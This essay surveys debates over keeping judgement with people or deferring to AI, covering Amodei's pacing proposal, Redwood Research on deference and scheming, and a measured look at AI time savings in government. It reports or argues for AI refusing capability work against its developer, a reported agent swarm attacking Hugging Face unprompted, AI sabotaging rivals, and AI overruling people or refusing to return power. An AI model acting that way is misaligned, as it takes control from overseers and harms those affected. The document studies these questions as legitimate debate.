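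Strategic advice also contains predictions that events can test. An adviser who recommends a ban on the pesticide might predict how many growers will switch to another chemical, and the regulator will know within a season whether that was right. Developers therefore get more feedback than the rarity of such decisions suggests. But if the regulator bans the pesticide everywhere, it will see only the results of that ban and cannot compare them with what would have happened under a ban limited to flowering.

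People face the same difficulty. A president handles a few major crises at most, and learns how well they went from voters, colleagues and historians, who are also unreliable judges. Sparse feedback is therefore a reason to distrust strategic judgement by people as well as by AI. The case for leaving it to people needs a further argument, perhaps that their mistakes vary more. A thousand officials who consult the same model could all make the same mistake at once, whereas officials thinking for themselves would probably make different ones. Wei Dai wants to make AI systems more competent, so his doubts support caution about relying on them now, rather than leaving these judgements to people permanently.

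### An AI that advises a pause

In that February post, he proposes training AI systems to be better strategists in the hope that they will recommend slowing down. He wants them to assess recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then build still more capable ones. A competent AI strategist might conclude that this is too dangerous while nobody, human or machine, is good enough at alignment or philosophy. It could then persuade people to pause and help them do it.

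Other writers have suggested that AI systems should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Wei Dai sees two problems. The systems may not be good enough strategists to refuse, just as many people who work on AI have not. And a model that disobeys its developer is misaligned in one sense, so the developer could probably train the refusal away. If the systems gave advice instead, the decision would stay with people. This plan assumes that AI systems of about human ability are already aligned. If they are not, he warns, being better at strategy would help them take control.

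One commenter on the post objected that plenty of people already understand the danger and lack only the power to coordinate the world. On this view, AI would make a difference by having more influence than these people, but an AI system with enough influence to stop its own development may have gained it by taking over. The commenter also feared that developers would train AI systems to underestimate the risks of further progress. This could happen unintentionally if the people rating the systems' answers disliked being told to stop.

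Another commenter expected strategic skill to improve anyway as models became more capable. In that case, the neglected work would be auditing AI advice and building institutions that all rivals trust, so that each knows the others have received the same warning. A third suggested that an AI system might find a way to greatly improve itself that was reasonably safe for the system. It would then have less reason to recommend a pause, even if the people affected had good reason to want one.

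The plan also requires people to recognise good strategic advice. If they can do this reliably, their ratings should have been good enough to train the adviser, and the feedback problem is smaller than Wei Dai thinks. If they cannot, they have little reason to trust the adviser when it recommends a pause. A government might still judge the advice better than graders could, because it can examine one recommendation for weeks while they have to rate thousands of answers quickly. But it would need those weeks before the pause that is supposed to provide more time.

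### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would have objected to training machines to judge at all. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy.

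In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a programmer can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He argued that people learn what matters by having bodies, growing up among other people and facing loss, and that a computer has no such life to learn from. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach a correct verdict or diagnosis, but thought it would always do so on a basis that no human being should accept.

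Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, gave a more recent version in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what computers do "reckoning", and reserved "judgement" for deliberation that rests on ethical commitment and suits the situation. Someone with judgement accepts that a description must fit the world, and cares when it doesn't. Smith thought that neither the older rule-based AI nor machine learning had judgement, though he did not rule out that a machine might one day have it.

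The pesticide case shows what he meant. If the regulator's records count only managed honeybee colonies, a reckoning system could predict very accurately how every option would affect that count without ever detecting that wild bumblebees were dying in the same fields. A person with judgement would see that the count no longer represented what the regulator cares about.

A language model asked what a colony count leaves out will probably mention wild bees. One practical reply to both writers is that the model's performance can be tested without first settling what judgement is. The regulator could collect past cases in which an official measure misled everyone, remove the outcomes, and see whether the model identifies the problem more often than the staff do. If it does, the regulator could use it for that task whether or not it cares about bees.

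The test would be less conclusive than it sounds. The model may have read about the famous oversights during training and could still miss a new kind, which is where, on Smith's account, it would fail. Somebody also has to decide which answers are correct, and on ethical questions this brings back the problem of unreliable graders. A better score would not answer Weizenbaum either, because he was asking what people should accept as a basis for decisions about their lives, and a prisoner is owed a reason for a verdict even when the verdict is right.

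Weizenbaum also worried that computers had arrived just in time to save institutions that would otherwise have had to change or collapse under growing demands. A regulator that uses AI to clear its backlog quickly may likewise never ask why it has so many cases, or whether its consultation has to come last.

### Buying time for people to judge

If judgement has to stay with people and they cannot make it much faster, they need more time. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate. Each party's systems would earn money and protect it from rivals. Once the people knew what they wanted, they would tell the systems how to use the resources they had built up. The proposal responds to the way competition pushes people to delegate to whichever AI is available first and to adopt whichever ideas spread best. Stopping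 competition while they deliberate would mean halting military rivalry and any economic development that might give someone an advantage later.

This arrangement hands most strategic judgement to machines and keeps ethical judgement with people. It therefore fails if Wei Dai is right that it is hard to train AI to be good at strategy, because a party whose AI was a poor strategist could lose everything before it finished deliberating. The arrangement also wouldn't fully protect deliberation. People reach better views by talking to others, but those conversations also give a rival's AI a chance to manipulate them. Wei Dai has also asked whether people deliberate well only because competition punishes those who lose touch with reality. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check and that losing it would be frightening, although he favours the separation overall.

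In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. An earlier essay of his compared democratic institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, as saanyaojha recounts in *Dario’s Treebeard Problem*. Their slowness is often a virtue, but AI developers improve their systems in cycles of weeks.

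He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

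Amodei's plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each leading developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. None of this would halt the training of new models. He believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

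When campaigners first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Studying the models of that period for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act in the world and deceive people, so researchers can learn from them. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time for alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), testing and better day-to-day operations.

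Most of this is research, which AI may speed up. Amodei also welcomes more time for public deliberation, which matters far more to the case for human judgement. A year is plenty of time for one pesticide decision, but may be too short to negotiate a treaty or replace the people in office.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss ways to slow the fastest period of change. Some resemble Amodei's, such as requiring tests before release. Another is for developers to improve their algorithms sooner, which would leave fewer easy gains for when AI begins to improve itself and might slow progress at its peak. People would also have good AI advice for longer before the hardest decisions. Someone who wants time for judgement could therefore favour going faster today, but the plan would be disastrous if the early push started the intelligence explosion without slowing its peak.

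### Would slowing down work?

Some critics think Amodei asks for far too little. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

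In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He also criticises Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that its safety practices influence other companies. He argues that Anthropic encourages the others to race by racing itself, and that it could set an example from second place.

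In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder, because developers might have to resume later from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which means matching the speed of development to what institutions can handle. But he complains that nobody has worked out what this means in practice, so supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would deliver. For instance, a limit on computing power would not stop a developer from finding a better algorithm.

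Smaller companies fear that a slowdown would protect the leaders. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) quotes David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, who says his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If everyone froze at once, that gap would remain and the company with the strongest model would dominate the market. If a limit instead applied only at the frontier, Bellamy's institute could keep going until it caught up, and the leaders would lose most of their advantage. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development.

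Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a summary of the argument (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), he adds that Amodei is not concerned enough to delay the sale. He also rejects the comparison between evaluators whom a company invites in and supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, which invited evaluators cannot do. The legislation in Amodei's second essay could meet that objection if it included penalties. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but the self-interest is a reason to want someone else to set the pace.

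The objection about China is harder to answer with better domestic rules. President Trump has said that China is the only one happy about fears of AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China calls the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has argued for a freeze negotiated between the US and China, according to NPR.

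Any such agreement would need verification. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Amodei's model is the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. An inspector inside the data centre, like the AI inspector that Forethought imagines, could measure how much computing power went into training, but would have more trouble measuring how quickly the resulting models were improving themselves.

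The same article describes a mathematical model of a race between two powers. Under some conditions, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. Under others, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The laggard stops racing if it comes to believe a catastrophe would harm it more, but a shortage of chips does not stop it. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with China might do more for a slowdown than the restrictions on chip exports that Amodei also supports.

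Delay also does harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure many others. Deciding how many cures to delay for a safer transition is an ethical judgement. Predicting how China would respond to an American pause is a strategic judgement, and Lifland's plan depends on getting it right with no earlier case to learn from.

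## The case for handing judgement over to AI

If people judge too slowly and nobody slows AI down, the remaining option is to let AI systems decide. Some people accept this reluctantly because they expect competition to leave no better choice, while others would welcome it because they expect AI to judge better than people do. Both groups are arguing for deference, which means acting on an AI system's judgement without being able to check it effectively.

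### When people become the slow part

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published in February 2026 by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, makes the case reluctantly. It predicts that as AI systems improve, a developer that insists on human decisions will fall further and further behind. It describes hypothetical projects in which thousands or even hundreds of thousands of copies of a model work together for months, each at perhaps 50 times human speed. In four months, each copy would do nearly 17 years' work. If such a project had to wait 20 days for a decision from a board as slow as the pesticide regulator's, each copy would lose almost three years of working time.

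He therefore expects AI systems to do almost all the work of building safer successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing a strategy. They would decide, for example, when to make AI more capable and when to spend the time on safety instead.

Deference comes in degrees. The regulator could defer to AI on a single task, such as estimating how growers would react to a ban, and do everything else itself. With partial deference, it might leave all its dealings with the pesticide industry to AI while the board still weighed farm income against protecting bees. With full deference, AI would run the whole policy, and nobody could stop it if it turned out to have harmful aims. The author expects developers to defer on particular tasks well before they defer fully.

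His argument applies mainly to parties in a race. An AI developer can lose its lead by deliberating, but a pesticide regulator that deliberates for 20 days isn't replaced by a faster one. He also thinks that buying more time for safety work would be much better than deferring to AI in a hurry, so an international agreement of the kind Lifland wants would weaken the case for deferring soon.

### What the AI systems would have to be like

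The AI systems must not scheme, that is, pretend to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. They must also do well on work that nobody can check, such as choosing an overall strategy for AI risk. Even an honest system could fail at this because such work provides only weak feedback, which worries Wei Dai.

Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers will deal with scheming separately. This is a large assumption, because the author thinks scheming would account for most of the remaining risk if a careful developer had months of lead time. He thinks somewhat more of the risk on the default course comes from deferring to systems that are not wise, competent or well aligned enough.

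He would aim for AI systems about as capable and wise as the best human experts, and as trustworthy as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. Those experts disagree strongly about what to do, but he names four prominent researchers with very different views and thinks any of them would reason well enough. Bad choices might make the work perhaps five times slower but not much more dangerous. Developers could also combine AI systems that reason in different ways.

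A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post pointed out that each expert acts on their own view rather than on a mixture of their colleagues' views, so AI systems modelled on experts might share that bias. The author replied that he had allowed for such biases, but conceded that companies might also prefer their own way of reasoning to a mixture.

He would defer to AI systems only slightly above the minimum ability required, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. These systems could then judge whether to trust stronger ones. He doesn't expect this to cause much delay, because human preparation is the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's argument. People would need at least a few months to make deference safe, so a system that worked 500 times faster than people would finish only a little sooner overall than one that worked 20 times faster.

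Testing the systems would be harder. Developers would have to predict how a system will behave on work they can't score, using results from tests they can score. They also couldn't try out the most dangerous actions in advance, such as building a smarter AI. The author expects "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months.

*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises a related objection from the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. People want AI to do this research because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model they train may repeat their mistakes. The best hope is probably that skills a model learns on problems with clear answers, such as forecasting, will carry over to alignment research. The Redwood paper says this might work but admits to having no great specific proposals.

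### The Basin of Good Deference

The first AI systems would not need to be perfect if they could improve their successors. The author says AI systems are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make the next generation more so. That generation would do the same for the one after it.

A toy model shows why the starting point matters. One number measures how flawed each generation of AI systems is, and each score is twice the square of the previous one because flawed systems are also worse at finding flaws. If the first generation scores 0.4, the next three score about 0.32, 0.20 and 0.08. If it scores 0.6, the next two score about 0.72 and 1.04. The boundary in this model is 0.5, but nobody knows where it would be for real AI systems. The author is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but not about how it works or how hard it would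 be to reach.

Staying in the basin also takes extra research, which the author measures as a "deference-goodness tax", a share of the research needed to make AI more capable. Suppose a developer needs six months of research to reach the next level of capability, and its rival will get there in seven. If the tax lengthens the work in proportion, a developer facing a 10 per cent tax takes 6.6 months and stays ahead. With a 50 per cent tax, it takes nine months and arrives two months after its rival. The author thinks the tax could be negligible or exceed 100 per cent, perhaps many times over. He expects it to fall eventually, because safety research should benefit more than capability research from cheap AI labour.

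The AI systems could gain more time by negotiating with foreign rivals, advocating new policies or sharing alignment methods. The author also mentions sabotaging foreign adversaries, but this could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. The systems would therefore need good strategic judgement before they had the extra time to improve it.

Redwood Research's author puts the chance that the systems successfully manage the risks, given a good start and about a month's lead, at over 90 per cent, with a question mark after the figure. He offers no calculation to support this personal judgement. The estimate also depends heavily on the good start. If a developer had only an even chance of one, and a bad start always ended in disaster, the overall chance of success would fall from 90 to 45 per cent. The author says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks, and that he is very uncertain how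 anyone would estimate the chance of success. He would still defer if the alternatives looked worse, for example because a less careful rival was about to overtake.

He wants people to keep control of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern Earth. The AI systems would remain corrigible, which means they would follow orders from a designated group of people, be honest with that group and let it change them or shut them down. The systems would deal with the immediate dangers and leave people free to decide later what kind of future they want.

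This would be hard in practice, because strategic work keeps raising ethical questions. In one example, an AI system lobbying a government has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, while a rival AI that it believes is scheming may be using extraordinary powers of persuasion on the same officials. If the system waits for people to settle the ethics, it may lose the argument. The same pressure led developers to defer to AI in the first place.

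People could also undermine deference by keeping too much control. A company's leaders might reject advice to slow down, or retrain a system that kept telling staff the company had been reckless. Deferring to AI also sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, so a company might refuse to defer but keep training. The author thinks this would be a mistake, because the company would take most of the risk without getting AI's help with safety.

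### Handing over ethical judgement as well

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI should make most high-stakes ethical decisions. He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He wants AI systems to revise their values in response to moral arguments, even if those values end up far from what people believe today.

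He expects AI to be more virtuous than people, because developers can train it to be good, while evolution did not select for morality. He also expects it to be much more intelligent, and fast enough to cope with rapid technological change. He suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job. But that impression comes from how models answer questions, where they lose nothing by being kind, and a president's virtues matter most when acting on them would lose an election.

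His other main premise is that people make terrible moral mistakes without noticing. Past societies oppressed large groups, fought unnecessary wars and tortured prisoners, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no comparable mistake. He thinks people may be making one now by ignoring the suffering of wild animals. In future, they may neglect digital minds (conscious beings that exist as software), which he thinks could vastly outnumber humans.

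He thinks better advice wouldn't be enough, because people often ignore moral conclusions that would require a sacrifice. Many people who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. They would also be most likely to reject the advice they most needed, since they would already have corrected the mistakes they didn't mind correcting. He therefore wants AI to have the authority to decide.

The essay compares three futures. In the best, AI directs the universe's resources according to the right values. In a compromise future, AI follows a mixture of reasonable moral views. In an unguided future, nobody directs resources towards any particular moral goal, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise future has less than a tenth of the value of the best, and the unguided future less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If the best future is worth 100, the unguided one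 is worth less than 1, so even a 2 per cent chance of the best would be worth more than the unguided future for certain.

In that sum, a failed handover is worth nothing, but it could be much worse. Suppose the best future is worth 100, and a handover has a 2 per cent chance of producing it and a 3 per cent chance of producing a future as bad as the best is good. The handover's expected value is then −1, and the unguided future is better. High stakes do not settle the question unless people can first make the worst failures very unlikely.

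He accepts this and sets six conditions. Before AI takes over most decisions, people should have strong evidence that it is not scheming. It should be skilled at philosophy and willing to keep revising its values, but otherwise have stable preferences. It should be far more intelligent than people and have a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company. People should also have spent some time consulting AI on high-stakes decisions.

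He opposes a permanent human veto, comparing it to letting an amateur overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The comparison works for predictions. If AI were consistently better than the regulator's board at forecasting colony losses, the board would probably make the forecasts worse by changing them. But chess players agree on what counts as winning. A board member who vetoes a pesticide ban because growers would lose their farms may accept the forecast and disagree only about whether protecting the bees justifies that loss.

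### Whose reflection?

Bentham's Bulldog would tell AI to pursue whatever is objectively good, if anything is. If nothing is, AI should find a compromise among the values that people would hold after ideal reflection. In one example, half of them would become totalists, who think a population is better the more total welfare it contains. Another 20 per cent would adopt a critical-level theory, on which an extra life makes things better only if its welfare is above a certain level. The remaining 30 per cent would hold a person-affecting view, which in its simplest form gives no moral reason to create extra happy people. AI would then decide as if these groups had seats in a parliament.

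These views can conflict sharply over the choice between 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each and 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A totalist prefers the larger population because its total welfare is 1,000 billion rather than 500 billion. A view with a critical level of 5 favours the smaller population, which scores 450 billion while the larger scores minus 4,000 billion. A parliament might find an option both sides could accept, such as fewer but much happier people, though how much each side gave up would depend on the voting rules.

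AI would also have to know what people would think after reflecting. One reader of Forethought's newsletter, who had voted for Brexit, doubted that the necessary information exists, saying that people kept explaining the reader's vote and were always wrong. A very capable AI could interview everyone, but it would still have to predict what people would conclude from reflection that most of them have never done, and their conclusions might depend on which arguments they heard first.

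An AI aligned with human values could adopt a morality that people reject if developers trained it to look for what is right rather than to follow people's present opinions. But if it acted against everyone's wishes because it had discovered better values, people would find it very hard to distinguish from a misaligned AI.

On Forethought's podcast, Bentham's Bulldog leaned towards telling AI to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection. He expects the two to converge in the end, in which case the choice of instruction would matter little. If they don't converge, an AI told to do what is objectively good could do something that people would reject however long they thought about it.

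He suggests a deal in which people keep the solar system and AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. Many people might accept this, because they care much more about what happens near Earth. He admits that the deal could still horrify them if AI filled distant galaxies with enormous numbers of people whose lives were barely worth living.

Companies and governments could also interfere with AI's reflection. One of Forethought's readers argued that whoever can rewrite a model's values could take over every institution it runs. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he wanted to hand power only to virtuous AI, and that an AI under a company's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that a company could build a virtuous system to win people's trust, then seize control of it after the handover.

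Bentham's Bulldog proposes two protections against this. Countries could build the AI together, or governments could require the leading models from rival companies to agree on a plan before anyone carried it out. Requiring agreement would help if one company had corrupted its model, but less so against mistakes the models shared, which are likely if they were trained on much the same text.

### Taking power back

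A handover to AI might be irreversible, but Bentham's Bulldog argues that leaving power with people is not obviously safer, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Ideally, he would include a legal process that let people take back control, at least if the handover came early, and train AI to be very cautious about making any values permanent.

People who keep power this year can hand it over next year, unless they do something irreversible in the meantime. But once they have given power to a much more capable AI, they can take it back only if the AI lets them. An AI that expected them to commit a moral catastrophe would have a moral reason to refuse.

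Redwood's corrigible AI would let people take back control even if it disagreed with their reasons. But it would also let them make the moral mistakes that Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to prevent. Someone who favours a handover has to decide whether an AI that obeys people when they are wrong is more dangerous than one that wrongly overrules them.

### Recognising moral progress

In a follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, though he does not estimate when. Even if such AI is impossible, he thinks AI is likely to come closer to those answers than people do.

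His best argument is that people seem to know many things that no test could confirm, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false signs of great age. Evolution did not select people for philosophical knowledge, so this knowledge must have come from more general abilities. AI might acquire similar abilities, and developers could also train it specifically for philosophy. The argument is more convincing for claims that nearly everyone accepts than for population ethics, where experts still disagree after decades of work.

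One plan, an "escalating ladder", would have human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the systems agree with them. Developers would use those grades to train systems slightly better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as a reader can admire a proof they could not have invented.

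Errors could build up from one generation to the next. If each generation had a 90 per cent chance of picking a better successor, the chance of ten correct choices in a row would be about 35 per cent. A later generation might correct an earlier mistake, but it might also have inherited the same mistaken standards. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote the paper on a century of change in a decade, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to.

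Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, suggested another plan. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. Some might rely more on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple general principles. Developers would test all of them on questions with known answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

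This would rule out systems that reason badly in general. But two systems could forecast colony losses equally well and still disagree about whether a bee's suffering matters. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that moral reasoning may lead to the right answer only if it starts from the right intuitions. He also concedes that an ideal follower of Kant, who held that some duties apply whatever the consequences, might reason as well as an ideal utilitarian. If so, better reasoning would not settle which of them was right.

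He therefore suggests using several methods and trusting the answers they agree on. Agreement would be good evidence if the systems had learned independently, but if they had all learned from human writing, it might show only which opinions are common in that writing.

### Could aligned AI corrupt human values?

People might keep the final say and still lose control of their values. Suppose a board member asks an AI system for the best arguments about how much a bee colony is worth. She finds them convincing and keeps asking for more, and after a year she values colonies very differently. The system did what she asked each time, but neither she nor anyone else can easily tell whether she has learned something or been misled.

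In his Effective Altruism Forum post *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, to help make the transition to a world with AGI go well. In a discussion with MacAskill under the post, Wei Dai commented that this would probably require a pause of several decades. For example, defending people against manipulation by AI might require understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, and philosophers have struggled with comparable questions for a long time.

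MacAskill also favoured slowing the period in which AI improves itself through better software alone, but thought the first few months of delay would do the most good. In his view, the benefit of lengthening this period grows no faster than the logarithm of its length. Extending it from six months to a year would therefore help at least as much as extending it from ten years to twenty, and would be far easier.

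Wei Dai replied that a good future may require people to solve several problems, not just one. He illustrated this with a formula in which the chance of solving one problem after a pause of x years might be

1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10).

The chance of solving one problem is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years and 87.5 per cent after twenty. If people must solve four such problems, each independent of the others, the chance of solving all four is about 6 per cent with no pause, 32 per cent after ten years and 59 per cent after twenty. The second decade then raises the chance slightly more than the first, while a single year raises it only from about 6 per cent to 8. The formula is an invented example, but it shows that MacAskill's conclusion depends on how many hard problems people have to solve.

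MacAskill also wanted developers to train AI to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and governments to make sure important decision-makers listened to the results. Wei Dai worried that this could backfire, because AI might again learn to fool its human graders. He also asked what would happen if leaders couldn't or shouldn't trust the results.

Another participant then asked MacAskill which, if any, of three positions he held. The descriptions were the questioner's, so they are not evidence of what MacAskill believes. The first position is that aligned AI could corrupt human values and a pause of decades would be preferable but is unrealistic, so the fallback is to make AI better at philosophy. The second is that this danger isn't real, and the future would be nearly ideal if each person received a share of the universe's resources and could trade with others.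 The third is that ordinary people's values could go wrong, but this would matter little because AI would make the important decisions.

Bentham's Bulldog holds a view close to the last of these positions. As the questioner put it, an AI that matched the best philosophers on familiar questions would be no more likely than they are to go wrong on new ones. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an AI that learned to answer familiar questions from human writing might still fail on a new one.

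The questioner suggested that if AI could perfectly simulate ideal human deliberation, handing reflection over to it would be at least as good as human reflection. But nobody has seen ideal human deliberation, so nobody could check the simulation against it. The questioner also noted that real leaders fall far short of this ideal, and that today's Claude might already reason better about philosophy than the US president. Wei Dai responded that different AI systems might give very different answers, and wondered what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's model. If systems do differ, a leader who defers to AI may still choose one whose answers match his own views.

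Wei Dai thinks that if nobody can arrange a pause, good strategic advice from AI may matter even more than good philosophy. He adds that AI might speed up both much more than it speeds up science, because neither has to wait for experiments.

In an interview with Wiblin in February 2026, MacAskill warned against aiming for one specific utopia, because nobody yet knows what the best future would be and locking in today's best guess could make its mistakes permanent. He wanted AI systems to care about society and help their users reflect, without promoting a single moral view. The board member's AI would show her the strongest arguments on every side, although it would still have to judge which were strongest.

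## How much time institutions have saved

Governments and companies have begun to report how much faster AI makes their work. Most of the figures count the staff hours spent on a single task. Far fewer show how long a whole decision takes from start to finish, and people rarely measure whether deciding faster made the decision worse.

### Sorting comments and redacting forms

In 2025, an independent commission reviewing the water industry in England and Wales received more than 50,000 responses to its call for evidence. Analysts normally read such responses and sort them into themes, such as nationalisation or climate resilience, but the commission used Consult, an AI tool the UK government had built. According to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted the responses in about two hours for £240, and experts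 then spent 22 hours checking the results.

People sorted only a sample of the responses by hand, so nobody directly measured how long the full set would have taken them. The baseline is instead the usual process, which the Consult team says in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* takes months and costs up to £100,000 per consultation. If that is roughly right, the tool saved a great deal of staff time. The government also projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of analysis a year, or 150 days for each of the roughly 500 consultations it runs. In September 2026 the team was still testing the tool on a small number of consultations and planned a wider release in 2027.

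To measure accuracy, the government compared Consult's themes for that sample with those chosen by two groups of experts. Consult's choices matched those of at least one group almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups' choices matched each other only 55 per cent of the time. The comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. If a third group of people matched each of the first two 55 per cent of the time, and both at once 35 per cent of the time, it would match at least one of them 75 per cent of the time (55 + 55 − 35) without being any better at sorting.

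The government also reports F1 scores, which give a fairer comparison. An F1 score measures how much two sets of labels overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Consult assigns ten labels, the experts assign eight, and seven are the same, the score is 2 × 7 / (10 + 8), or about 0.78. Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against the other, and the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. By this measure Consult sorted about as well as the experts, although we can't tell from the score which labels were right when they disagreed.

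The 22 hours of checking probably covered only a sample. In an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response and left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of responses. At that pace, checking 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. Checking a sample is reasonable, but it may not reveal a theme missing from Consult's list. The Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, which summarises the Scottish trial, lists better detection of missing themes as a needed improvement.

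The responses also varied less than one would expect from so many. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114, of which 48,345 came through campaigns run by four organisations. Only 1,605 came through the official website. Water companies, regulators and charities sent long submissions in their own formats, and the commission's policy experts read these individually, so people still did the slowest reading.

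It is unclear whether any of this brought the decision forward. The call for evidence closed on 23 April 2025, and the commission published its final report 89 days later. The government says Consult helped to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, but does not say by how much. Without Consult, months of manual sorting might have delayed the report, or the commission might have hired more people and published on the same date. After the report, the UK and Welsh governments still had to respond, consult on proposals and possibly legislate, according to the outcome page of the Independent Water Commission's *Independent Commission for Water*.

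A pilot in King County, Washington, used AI for a much smaller task, removing sensitive personal information from older homeowners' applications for a property tax exemption. *AI can help government work better*, a FedScoop article by Paul Decker, chief executive of the research company Mathematica, reports county officials' estimate that this cut the time per application from 30 minutes to less than five seconds. That is too short for a person to check what the system removed, so any checking would take extra time.

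The county would save about 500 staff hours for every 1,000 applications. But a homeowner who used to wait six weeks would get an answer only half an hour sooner, unless a staff shortage caused the wait and the county used the saved hours to clear its backlog. Decker also imagines an "eligibility copilot" that would read benefit applicants' payslips and check them against the rules. That could shorten a wait that matters more to people, but he offers no measurements.

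### Nuclear licences

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which decides whether companies may build and run reactors, estimates its review times in months, so it is a better place to look for savings in elapsed time. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening reviews, and it puts the saving at months.

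There were other reasons for reviews to get shorter. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set deadlines of 18 months for reviewing applications for new reactors and 12 months for applications to keep existing ones running. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that a year later the agency announced it had finished its fastest ever review of a second licence renewal, for the Robinson plant, in under 12 months. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, called the order "the catalyst" for the year's results.

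The NRC's list of efficiency measures includes drafting safety evaluations earlier and cutting its estimates of review times by at least 15 per cent. The list also includes AI, partly as a pilot project on a uranium enrichment application. In March 2026, three months before the claim about saving months, Sall described the agency's adoption of AI as "small steps" in FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). AI may well have helped, but nobody can work out its share from the overall fall in review times.

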